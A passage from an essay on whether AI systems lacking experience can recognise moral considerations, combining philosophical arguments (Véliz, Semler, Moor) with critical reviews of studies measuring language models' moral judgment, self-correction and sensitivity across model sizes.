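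Participants expected both competence and motivation to rise. In the last study, 365 people rated how much the leap in intelligence would change each. For the AI, the average expected increase was 1.25 standard deviations in competence and 0.92 in motivation, both large effects. Participants also expected the smarter AI to be more trustworthy and more dangerous, although the results on danger varied from study to study.

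These findings are about observers, UK residents who read short descriptions of an imaginary system and answered questions about it. Nobody measured what any machine recognised or cared about. If OmegaAI had been real and indifferent to everyone, the participants would have given the same ratings, because they would have read the same descriptions. A widespread belief can still be true, and Myers and Everett say their results don't depend on whether the orthogonality thesis is correct.

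The studies do give a reason to be cautious about dismissing the paperclip maker on the grounds that anything so intelligent would realise its goal was pointless. If people readily infer good motives even from a bare description of skill at reaching goals, their confidence in that inference is poor evidence that it is sound.

Inferring good moral judgment from intelligence may still work fairly well for today's commercial chatbots. Myers and Everett note that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead is most likely to misjudge a capable model that never had such training or has had it removed.

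## Whether a system without experience could be morally aware

Darwin traced conscience to sympathy, which is a feeling. A machine might have something that serves the same function, such as a standing goal that people fare well, without feeling anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine could recognise a wrong or could only behave as though it did.

A system without experience would lack phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. Access consciousness means only that a mind can use a piece of information in reasoning, memory and action. A booking assistant that reads a note about another guest's wheelchair and takes it into account has something like access to the note, whether or not it experiences reading it.

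Most of this debate concerns moral agents, beings that can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. Moral awareness requires less, since a being could notice that harm counts against an act without being answerable for what it does. An argument that machines can't be moral agents therefore applies to moral awareness only if it shows that they can't notice moral reasons.

### Moral zombies

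In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and screams, but feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines one that also acts morally and immorally just as people do. It gives to charity and sometimes betrays its friends, but feels no joy when it saves a life or guilt when it ends one. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble such creatures in part, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without experiencing anything.

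Véliz argues that a moral zombie could not be a moral agent. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding why it matters, and understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. The "values" of such a system would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

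Véliz requires only a sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

She also argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by searching the poorest postcodes, and does not consider whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people. Her argument describes that software well, but it fits a present-day language model badly. A user can explain to an AI booking agent in ordinary words why it should not book a room, and the agent will often change its plan. Véliz could reply that the words are just another input to a system that cares about nothing they describe. That may be so, but this reply relies entirely on her claim about experience, because she can no longer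 support it by pointing to the rigidity of algorithms.

The same is largely true of her worry about proxies. A programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but it would then not vaccinate children until someone added an exception. Language models handle the vaccination case without a written exception, though they may still get less familiar cases wrong.

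### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons in 2015. The first, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) presents it, is that no machine can exercise moral judgment, because that would require someone to reduce moral judgment to an exhaustive set of principles, and nobody can. The post replies that a machine could instead learn from large sets of sample cases. That reply is much stronger now that language models discuss moral cases sensibly, although nobody gave them a complete list of rules.

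The other objection, from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, is that a weapon could not act for the right reasons even if it chose its targets as well as the best human soldier. They compare the weapon to a racist who enlists in a just war because most of the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. He kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill, yet most of us would think something was badly wrong with what he was doing. They also discuss a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is unmoved by the moral case for them.

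The sociopath is the closer comparison, since a machine need not hate anyone. We may be uneasy about him partly because we don't trust him when nobody is watching, and that worry would not apply to a weapon known to be reliable. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time and a machine that does so 5 percent of the time. Many people would choose the machine, and Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers may act for bad reasons, so a weapon that cannot do so could be preferable. But this concerns whether to deploy a soldier or a weapon, and it leaves open whether the weapon recognises any reasons.

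On one common view, acting for a reason means acting from a belief and a desire. On another, it means taking some fact to count in favour of the act. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) think machines can do neither, but they mention consciousness only as one thing that moral judgment might require, alongside practical wisdom. Jenkins and Purves later argued, with Brian Talbot, that robots can't act for reasons because they lack consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) objects that they never explain why a system without consciousness couldn't act for reasons.

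### A robot with everything except experience

Semler, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines joining a team of engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. She argues that moral agency requires four capacities and that the robot could have all of them:

1. It could act intentionally.
2. It could possess moral concepts.
3. It could respond to moral reasons.
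4. It could understand why acts are right or wrong.

Semler supports the first premise with the standard theory that an action is intentional if it is caused in the right way by states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller uses her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Her desire is whatever state combines with her beliefs to make her look for one.

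The traveller and the teacher are both conscious, though, and some philosophers think an unconscious belief counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. Semler's examples show that a belief needn't come with a feeling, but not that a being with no feelings could have beliefs. She has a better argument from the leading theories of belief, which define it by internal representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, none of which requires experience.

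Under the second premise, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone can have the concept of sandpaper without ever touching any. Pain is a harder case, but people use a third-person concept of it whenever they think about somebody else's pain. A robot with this concept would know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

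Semler's third premise matters most for moral awareness. She divides responsiveness to reasons into noticing morally relevant features, treating them as reasons, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant and then count it against the short path. Someone who does both is morally aware, whatever he goes on to do. She argues that a robot could do both by using descriptions of what is happening, or knowledge of the physical signs of pain, where people often rely on feeling.

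For the fourth, she borrows an account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and apply the same reasoning to a similar case. Semler adds that cognitive empathy, or representing what others feel, would give the robot the reasons it needs even if it never shared those feelings.

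Semler admits that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, so her robot is partly speculative. She claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof. Anyone who thinks moral understanding requires consciousness must now say which capacity needs it, or name a further one that does, rather than treat the requirement as obvious.

### Functional accounts

Other philosophers set a lower bar. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They describe a system at a chosen level of abstraction, meaning a particular set of things an observer can measure about it. At that level, the system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

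- It is interactive, so it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- It is autonomous, so it can also change state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on the measurements. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For the booking assistant, the measurement might be the number of guests left without a usable room, and the threshold zero. An assistant that never crossed it would count as morally good even if it avoided accessible rooms only because they cost more. This reasonably describes moral performance, but it makes no use of moral awareness. Floridi and Sanders also separate being a moral agent from being responsible. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise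 or blame.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, give more weight to what a machine can detect. In the scheme Yale Scientific describes, technology varies in autonomy (what it has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (which inputs it can use in deciding). A hammer has neither, but a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Wallach and Allen say a machine has operational morality when its designers have anticipated the situations it will meet and built in the responses, and functional morality when it can assess some moral considerations itself.

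Engineers can use this scheme to compare machines without settling whether any of them feels anything. It also helps them identify worrying cases, such as a booking assistant that has wide freedom to act but little ability to notice whom it affects. But sensitivity to inputs is only part of moral awareness, because a machine can detect a morally relevant fact and make no moral use of it.

### Where a language model fits

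The philosopher James Moor proposed the best-known classification of ethical machines. He distinguishes four kinds, and one machine can belong to several:

- An ethical impact agent has effects that are good or bad for people, whether anyone intended them or not. The robotic camel jockeys of Qatar are an example, because they reduced the exploitation of child jockeys.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and gives out the right amount.
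- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (states that are about things, such as beliefs) and free will. A normal adult human is the standard example.

A present-day language model is certainly an ethical impact agent. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI as implicit agents, arguing that its moral behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints and not from reasoning about values. That description fits a filter that blocks a list of words, and perhaps some of a language model's more automatic refusals, but it doesn't fit how a capable model answers a question about the accessible room. Although no developer wrote a response for that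 case, the model can name the other guest's need, weigh it against the client's wish, and revise its answer when told that the guest has cancelled.

Such a model therefore counts as an explicit agent, at least in the weaker sense allowed by *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), which requires only that an agent act as if it had general principles and could fit them to the situation. Moor also wanted explicit agents to act from ethics, not merely in line with it, and proposed judging this mainly by asking a robot to justify its decisions. This is a weak test for a language model, which has learned from an enormous number of human justifications. A model that gives a good justification when asked may still not notice the same consideration unprompted, halfway through a booking, so it can be an explicit agent in conversation but little more than an ethical impact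 agent when carrying out a task.

Nobody has shown that a language model has experiences, so there are no good grounds for calling one a full ethical agent. Moor thought that robot ethics could progress without settling whether any machine could be one. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* compares ethics to chess, which a computer plays well without being conscious because it has the right information and processes it well. The comparison assumes that ethics, like chess, is mainly a matter of making good moves, which Véliz denies.

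Véliz thinks that nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience, so there is no gap between explicit and full agents. If language models have no experiences, they look like counterexamples, because they seem to pick out ethical problems and respond sensibly to them. To rule them out, she would have to mean more than this by "identify".

### How philosophers divide

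The people who think consciousness is necessary don't agree on why. In Semler's survey of the debate, some say that a being needs it to have intentions, others that it needs it to deliberate, and others that nobody can understand wrongness without moral emotions. Their opponents divide as well. Floridi and Sanders loosen the definition of a moral agent, while Semler keeps a demanding one and argues that a machine could still meet it. (The two sides are also close colleagues, since Véliz and Hills supervised the doctoral thesis that Semler (2025) wrote at Oxford.)

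Many theorists of group agency accept companies as moral agents, although few think a company is conscious. This gives Semler's argument only limited support, because a company's members are conscious and do its thinking.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One could object that people recognised gold long before they knew what it was made of, and that they normally assume other people are conscious. Gudmunsen therefore claims only that people don't know which nonhumans are conscious, but this leaves fewer judgments to support the argument, since people seldom regard animals as moral agents. Gudmunsen also thinks that artificial agents normally fall short of moral agency because they are not both autonomous and responsive to moral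 reasons, and those that do respond may simply be deferring to someone else's moral judgment.

According to Czyszczoń, the debate has shifted from what machines are to practical questions such as who is responsible when they fail. Véliz shares that concern, warning that calling an algorithm a moral agent may let those who designed and deployed it escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it isn't evidence about what a machine can recognise.

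### Two test cases

Imagine a woman who has never been able to feel physical pain. She sees a boy pressing a lit cigarette against a dog and knows at once that this is cruel. She learned about burns from what people told her and from watching their faces.

If nobody could understand the wrong of inflicting pain without having felt it, a woman who has never felt pain couldn't understand why hurting a dog is wrong, which is hard to believe. Véliz could answer that the woman has felt grief, fear and nausea, so she knows what it is like to feel bad and can extend that knowledge to the dog. Understanding would then require having had some unpleasant feeling, but not necessarily pain. Semler doubts that extending one's own feelings in this way contributes much to moral understanding. Someone who has been sad doesn't understand depression on that basis alone, and a depressed friend could fairly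 resent the suggestion.

This objection is weaker when applied to a being that has never felt anything. A person who has seen only blue and yellow can form some idea of green, but a person who has never seen at all has much less to start from. The woman's case makes it doubtful that one must have felt pain to recognise cruelty, but it can't show that one could recognise it without any feelings at all.

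Suppose a hotel chain installs a system that detects every harm its bookings cause but feels nothing. If the system only logs the harms, it is like an excellent smoke alarm, because it doesn't treat them as counting against anything. But suppose it also blocks bookings that do serious harm, allows a trivial harm for the sake of a large benefit, and gives reasons that apply equally well to new cases. It then does everything that moral recognition seems to involve. Véliz would still say that it has only a list with weights, though she couldn't point to a harm it had overlooked. Whether it lacks anything that matters depends on what experience contributes.

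### Evidence, meaning and motive

Experience could supply evidence about harm. People who see someone trap a finger flinch, and so notice that something is wrong before they have thought about it. If this is all that experience contributes, a machine without it has a practical handicap that other evidence could make up for. Moor suggests giving robots a theory of human needs and of the behaviour that reveals them, so that the robots can infer what they can't feel. People do something similar when they take an octopus's suffering seriously without being able to imagine it. Feelings can also mislead, as when fear or frustration distorts a soldier's judgment. Researchers can measure how well a machine recognises harm without feelings, and it may do worst with infants and animals, who can't describe what hurts.

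Experience could instead be part of what "harm" or "wrong" means. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares "morally wrong" to "red". A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches could make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people do, but he thinks she would miss some connections, such as those between colours and moods. Semler replies that denying her the concept of red is too strict, and that she could learn that blue calms people and even work out why.

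Semler is probably right that the woman has the concept, but Rodogno could still be right that she is missing part of it. If fully grasping why suffering is bad requires knowing what it is like, an unfeeling machine could not gain that understanding by becoming more accurate. It could know that harm counts against an act, and roughly how much, but it would know less than a person does about what makes harm bad. It would still meet the recognition-only definition of moral awareness. Knowing what suffering is like also matters less for some wrongs than for others. When a clerk secretly moves a friend to the top of a waiting list, nobody may feel anything, and having felt pain does little to help someone see why the act is unfair.

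The remaining possibility is that experience supplies the motive to prevent harm. Véliz agrees with Hume that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally, and concludes that a system without feelings would have no moral motivation. Semler answers that desires needn't be felt, so an unfeeling robot could want other people to be well off and act on that desire. She adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people do good only for how it makes them feel. Her answer is convincing if a desire is whatever leads an agent to pursue a result.

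Even if Véliz is right that a motive must be felt, a machine without experience could still recognise that another guest's need counts against a booking. Experience also does not guarantee the motive, since people with psychopathy have experiences, and Véliz accepts that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that some of them may feel too little to be moved by what others feel. That finding is a correlation, and many people who tolerate pain well are kind. If engineers did make a machine conscious, they would still have to make it care about others.

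## What happens to moral judgment as language models grow

Researchers can't yet check whether a language model feels anything, but they can compare the answers to moral questions given by models ranging from under a billion parameters to about a trillion. Size is only a rough guide to cognitive complexity. Still, if moral awareness emerges from complexity, larger models should generally be better at noticing what matters morally. Studies since 2023 have found that some moral abilities improve with size, but most of these studies measured moral judgment rather than this ability to notice, and the larger models often differed in training as well as size.

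### Correcting a biased answer on request

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would avoid harmful answers if simply asked to, an ability they called moral self-correction. They used models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with human feedback.

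In one test, the model gets a passage about a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a ride on a phone, and must choose which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The passage doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that relies on a stereotype picks the grandfather. The bias score is 1 if every answer that names someone fits the stereotype, and 0 if the answers lean neither way.

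When Ganguli and colleagues asked models only the question, the bias score stayed near 0 until models reached 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20. A model that names people at random also scores 0, so the small models weren't necessarily fair. Adding a request to avoid stereotypes cut the largest model's score by about 43 percent. Also asking it to write out how to avoid bias before answering cut the score by about 84 percent. The researchers concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters because models of that size can follow instructions and have learned concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination.

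The larger models had evidently learned enough about stereotypes to avoid them, but they relied on them more than the smaller models did unless someone asked them not to. Their behavior without that request matters more for judging moral awareness. A booking assistant that considers other guests only when its client reminds it to shows little moral sensitivity, even though it has some moral knowledge.

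In another test, models filled in a pronoun for a person in a given occupation, such as a nurse. Depending on the instruction, the largest model's choices either had no correlation with the real share of women in each job or matched it almost perfectly. Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which was fairer. The result shows that people could steer the model towards either idea of fairness, but not that the model recognised one of them as right.

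Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, refuted the claim that moral self-correction requires 22 billion parameters. They found it in Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and careful safety training. On questions about stereotypes, Phi-3 beat every Llama-2 model they tried, including one 18 times its size. They proposed 3.8 billion as the new threshold, but the smaller models in their study differed from Phi-3 in much more than size. Two were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and couldn't answer in the right format.

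They also told models to give biased answers. Two of the Llama-2 models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, became more biased on every task. If a model becomes fairer or less fair on request, the test mostly measures how well it follows instructions.

A model might also correct an answer without being able to identify what was wrong with it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about age, a request to avoid bias raised one model's share of unbiased answers from 59 to 87 percent, and having it reason before answering raised the share to 99 percent. But for four of the six kinds of bias examined, self-correction made the model worse at naming the group that a passage stereotyped. It also had trouble picking the less toxic of two of its own answers, even though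 its later answers were usually less toxic.

"Innate" is an odd word for something that gets all its abilities from training. The finding is still important because it shows that a model can produce a better answer without recognising that it is better. Kohlberg found the reverse in children, who could follow moral arguments they couldn't yet produce.

### A scaling law for agreement with people

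The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) reports a test of similar dilemmas on 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations were the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off.

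The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the age of the people, how many there were, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much a change, for example from old to young, altered the chance that the model would spare someone. This gives nine numbers for a model, *m*₁ to *m*₉, and nine for the human average, *h*₁ to *h*₉. The distance between them is

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²].

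Larger models were closer to people. If *S* is the number of parameters, *D* was roughly proportional to *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>.

A tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by 10<sup>−0.10</sup>, or about 0.79, which is a reduction of about 21 percent. A hundredfold increase reduces it by about 37 percent. Halving the distance through size alone would take 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as many parameters, such as about 10 trillion instead of 10 billion. The fit has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale). The curve falls smoothly and shows no sign of a capacity that switches on at a certain size.

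Extended reasoning also helped, especially in small models. Takemoto's coefficients imply that it reduces the distance by about 30 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only by about 9 percent for one with 100 billion. Making the small model ten times larger would reduce the distance by less than extended reasoning does. Working through a case in writing may therefore be a more direct way to increase cognitive complexity than adding parameters.

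But agreeing with people is different from being morally aware. A spreadsheet containing the nine human averages would have a distance of zero from them. The dilemmas also list every feature that varies, so a model never has to find the ones that matter. And some of the human preferences are hard to defend. People in the original experiment were more likely to spare those who had high social status or were physically fit. A model that ignored status on principle would score worse.

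An average also hides disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments when most people agreed, but did not capture the range of views when people disagreed. The models also drew on a narrower set of values than people did.

Small changes in wording can also affect the choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a change with no moral relevance, was enough to shift models' answers. Takemoto gave every model the same prompts, so the overall trend may well hold under other wordings, but the distance for any one model is less certain than it looks.

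### High marks on Kohlberg's scale

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues tested whether larger language models reach higher stages on Kohlberg's scale of moral development. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

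| Kohlberg's stage | Share of models' answers | Typical share among people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86 percent of the answers were at Stages 5 and 6. Model size had a real but small effect, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in stage. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, and the averages for all the models ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00. The wording of the prompt had no significant effect.

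Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two usually matched, but some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch, which they call moral decoupling, was strongest in some medium-sized models and weakest in the largest models trained for reasoning. The researchers conclude that models engage in "moral ventriloquism", having learned from training to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such language.

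This conclusion assumes that a model with real moral competence would go through the stages in the same order as people and end up with a similar spread of scores. It's unclear why it should, since its training text contains arguments from every stage at once. An adult who learns French from books may start with formal sentences, skip baby talk, and still understand what the sentences mean. The unusual order shows that models learn differently from children, but they could still have acquired real moral competence.

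The scoring is another weakness. The three models that acted as judges agreed closely, with averages of 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47, but they may share a bias. Developers train such models to favour talk of rights, dignity and universal principles, and Kohlberg described his highest stages in the same terms. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their argument circular, and recommend checking the scores against human ones. The 31 percent at Stage 6 is a particular reason for doubt, because Kohlberg had stopped scoring that stage.

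The case for ventriloquism also relies on each model staying at nearly the same stage across the six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues report a consistency of over 0.90 for every model, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although elsewhere they describe one model's consistency as notably low. They infer that the models produce "logically indistinguishable responses" to different problems. But a stage describes the form of an argument, not its content. Someone might defend Heinz because life matters more than property, and tell the patient the truth because people have a right to decide about their own treatment. Both answers could score at Stage 5. Kohlberg also expected people to reason at much the same stage across dilemmas.

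Their own results show that the models' choices depended on the case. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor dilemma. They were divided on the other two.

Moral decoupling would be the best evidence for ventriloquism if the measure were sound. But in at least one analysis, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice, whereas Kohlberg's stages don't depend on the verdict. A person could decide on Stage 5 grounds that the doctor should follow the rule, and this analysis would count that as a mismatch between reasoning and verdict. A clearer case of decoupling would be an answer in which the reasoning is that a life outweighs any amount of property but the verdict is that Heinz should not steal the drug.

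Finally, they attribute the high-minded language to training with human feedback, but every model in the study had some such training. As a partial comparison, they point to a model tuned for writing code, which they say had less moral training and scored lower. But its average of 5.33 was higher than the 5.00 of a general model of about the same size from the same developer.

Kasat and colleagues are right that we can learn little about a language model from a high stage score, since the Heinz dilemma and discussions of it have been in print for decades. But that doesn't show that the models lack moral understanding.

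### What a better test would have to rule out

In February 2026, *Nature* published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper on moral performance and moral competence by Haas, Bridgers, Joshua May and colleagues. They argue that researchers should test for competence, which they think would help people predict how a model will behave in new situations and decide how far to trust it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the three difficulties they raise.

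- The facsimile problem is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training text instead of reasoning about the case. Any famous dilemma has this problem.
- Moral multidimensionality means that a good answer depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral in themselves. In the hotel case, the distance to the other hotel is an ordinary fact, but it affects whether the client can reasonably give up the accessible room.
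- Pluralism is a difficulty because a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. If it argues as a utilitarian for one user and as a Kantian for the next, it isn't obvious which answer to treat as its own.

The facsimile problem applies most directly to Kasat and colleagues' study. Takemoto's distance measure compares each model with a single average, so it doesn't account for pluralism. A larger sample of the same questions would solve neither problem. Researchers need unfamiliar cases that differ in a single relevant fact.

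*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) proposes measuring a model's moral competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with people, and doing so before anyone decides which values the model should have. This would avoid rewarding a model for copying popular prejudices. But a callous agent can be perfectly consistent, so structure can't be the whole test of moral awareness.

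### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Most tests make it easy for language models to recognize what is morally relevant. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethics. All but one asked for verdicts, and three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only a third examined whether models could identify or weigh the morally relevant features of a case. The review found just one paper in which models had to find those features themselves in a raw stream of information.

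Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments in 2025 that show how much this matters. They asked six models and members of the public to list the morally relevant features of short stories, weigh and explain them, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Hundreds of other people, who were not experts in ethics, then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate a score β for each model, with the human answers set at 0. The curve used in the Rasch analysis of Kohlberg's stages also converts β into the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one.

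The 12 stories in the first experiment came from earlier research and presented the moral problem clearly. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any measure. At identifying moral features, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer to a human one about 58 percent of the time.

In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words, and mixed the relevant features in with irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35, or about 41 percent, and the other two were at about 45 and 47 percent. The remaining three models did about as well as people. None of the models was significantly worse than people at explaining the features it had listed or drawing a conclusion from them.

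These differences are modest, and the comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story. Judges may also have reacted to the models' style. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which could mean that moral sensitivity doesn't depend on philosophical training, or that these judges couldn't recognise expertise. Even so, several models lost their advantage when they had to find the moral features without obvious cues, which is the part of the task closest to moral awareness.

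Members of the same team reached a more optimistic result in July 2026. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* presents 1,000 new cases and tests eight models. The researchers added short emotional stories, irrelevant details, and the transcript of an unrelated chat as distractions. These changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists remained much the same.

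The two results may be compatible. For the 2026 test, the researchers kept only cases rich in words with moral associations and chose the clearest examples, whereas in 2025 they had removed such words. A model might ignore a page of irrelevant text around "betrayed" and "humiliated" and still miss a betrayal described in neutral language. The newer test also measures only stability, and relies on earlier research for the assumption that models name the right features when there are no distractions. The models had also improved between the two tests, which could explain some of the difference.

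Recognizing the same considerations each time doesn't guarantee consistent judgment either. The emotional stories came from an earlier study. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that in that study, such distractions could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A model might list the same considerations with or without a sad story, but weigh them differently.

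All of these experiments ask the model for moral features or a moral judgment, which reveals that morality is at issue. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute essay, calls current systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human" and recommends asking a capable model about any moral problem you like, which also reveals that morality is at issue. This is a fair way to see how well the model reasons about a problem someone has already noticed, but the booking assistant has to notice the problem while filling in a form.

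### Reading the reasoning

Many recent models write out their thinking before they answer. *MoReBench* (October 2025) is a set of tests that scores this text on 1,000 dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning. A model meets some criteria by identifying a certain consideration, and others by weighing competing considerations sensibly or avoiding harmful advice. The criteria don't seem to favour one verdict, since good essays by experts scored about the same whichever side they took.

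On average, the models satisfied about 81 percent of the criteria on avoiding harm, 53 percent on identifying considerations, and 48 percent on integrating them logically. In one case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike GPT-5-mini, failed to connect students' growing dependence on the tutors with the risk that the students would soon play worse in tournaments. The complexity view would predict this kind of failure, because the model had to use one consideration to work out another.

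The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families, and in three of them the smallest did. This may be because small models write down more of their thinking, which gives them more chances to satisfy a criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But the correction halves the score of a text that is twice as long, so it may just favor shorter texts. Comparing models from different companies is also difficult because developers of closed models tend to publish only summaries of their models' thinking.

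Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. If moral reasoning came automatically with general ability, one would expect some correlation. But the test covered only very capable reasoning models, and a correlation can be hard to see within such a narrow range of ability.

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that *MoReBench* underestimates models because an answer to a dilemma normally develops a few considerations and leaves out others. They instead asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed. Four much smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covered 81 to 86 percent.

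This is one of the most informative results so far on the emergence claim. When asked to list everything that matters in a case, a model with 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as some of the largest. When asked only to answer the dilemma, small models, including that one, scored 54 to 58 percent, while the leading models scored 68 to 72 percent. The small models seem able to identify most of the considerations but use fewer of them unless asked to list them.

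Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, and had language models rewrite 44 percent of them in more general terms. The average score then rose from 71 to 89 percent. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. But a model with 4 billion parameters also scored 89 percent on the new criteria, and a test that almost every model passes is little use for telling which models notice more. Listing considerations has a similar weakness as a test, because a long list of things that usually matter, such as consent, honesty and the interests of everyone affected, will cover much of most dilemmas.

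### Is it size or training?

To separate the effects of size and feedback training, researchers would ideally test models of several sizes before any training with human feedback and again as that training progresses. Ganguli and colleagues came closest, saving versions of each model at several points between 50 and 1,000 steps of feedback training, but they didn't test any model before that training began.

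In one of their experiments, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a course, and the researchers changed only the student's race. They told the 175-billion-parameter model to ignore race. After 50 steps of feedback training, it was still about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one. By 600 steps the difference had disappeared, and by 1,000 steps the model was about 10 points more likely to recommend the Black student. The model's size stayed the same, so training alone produced the shift of about 25 points. Because the model ended up favoring the Black student instead of treating the two equally, the change is hard to describe as a growing recognition that race was irrelevant.

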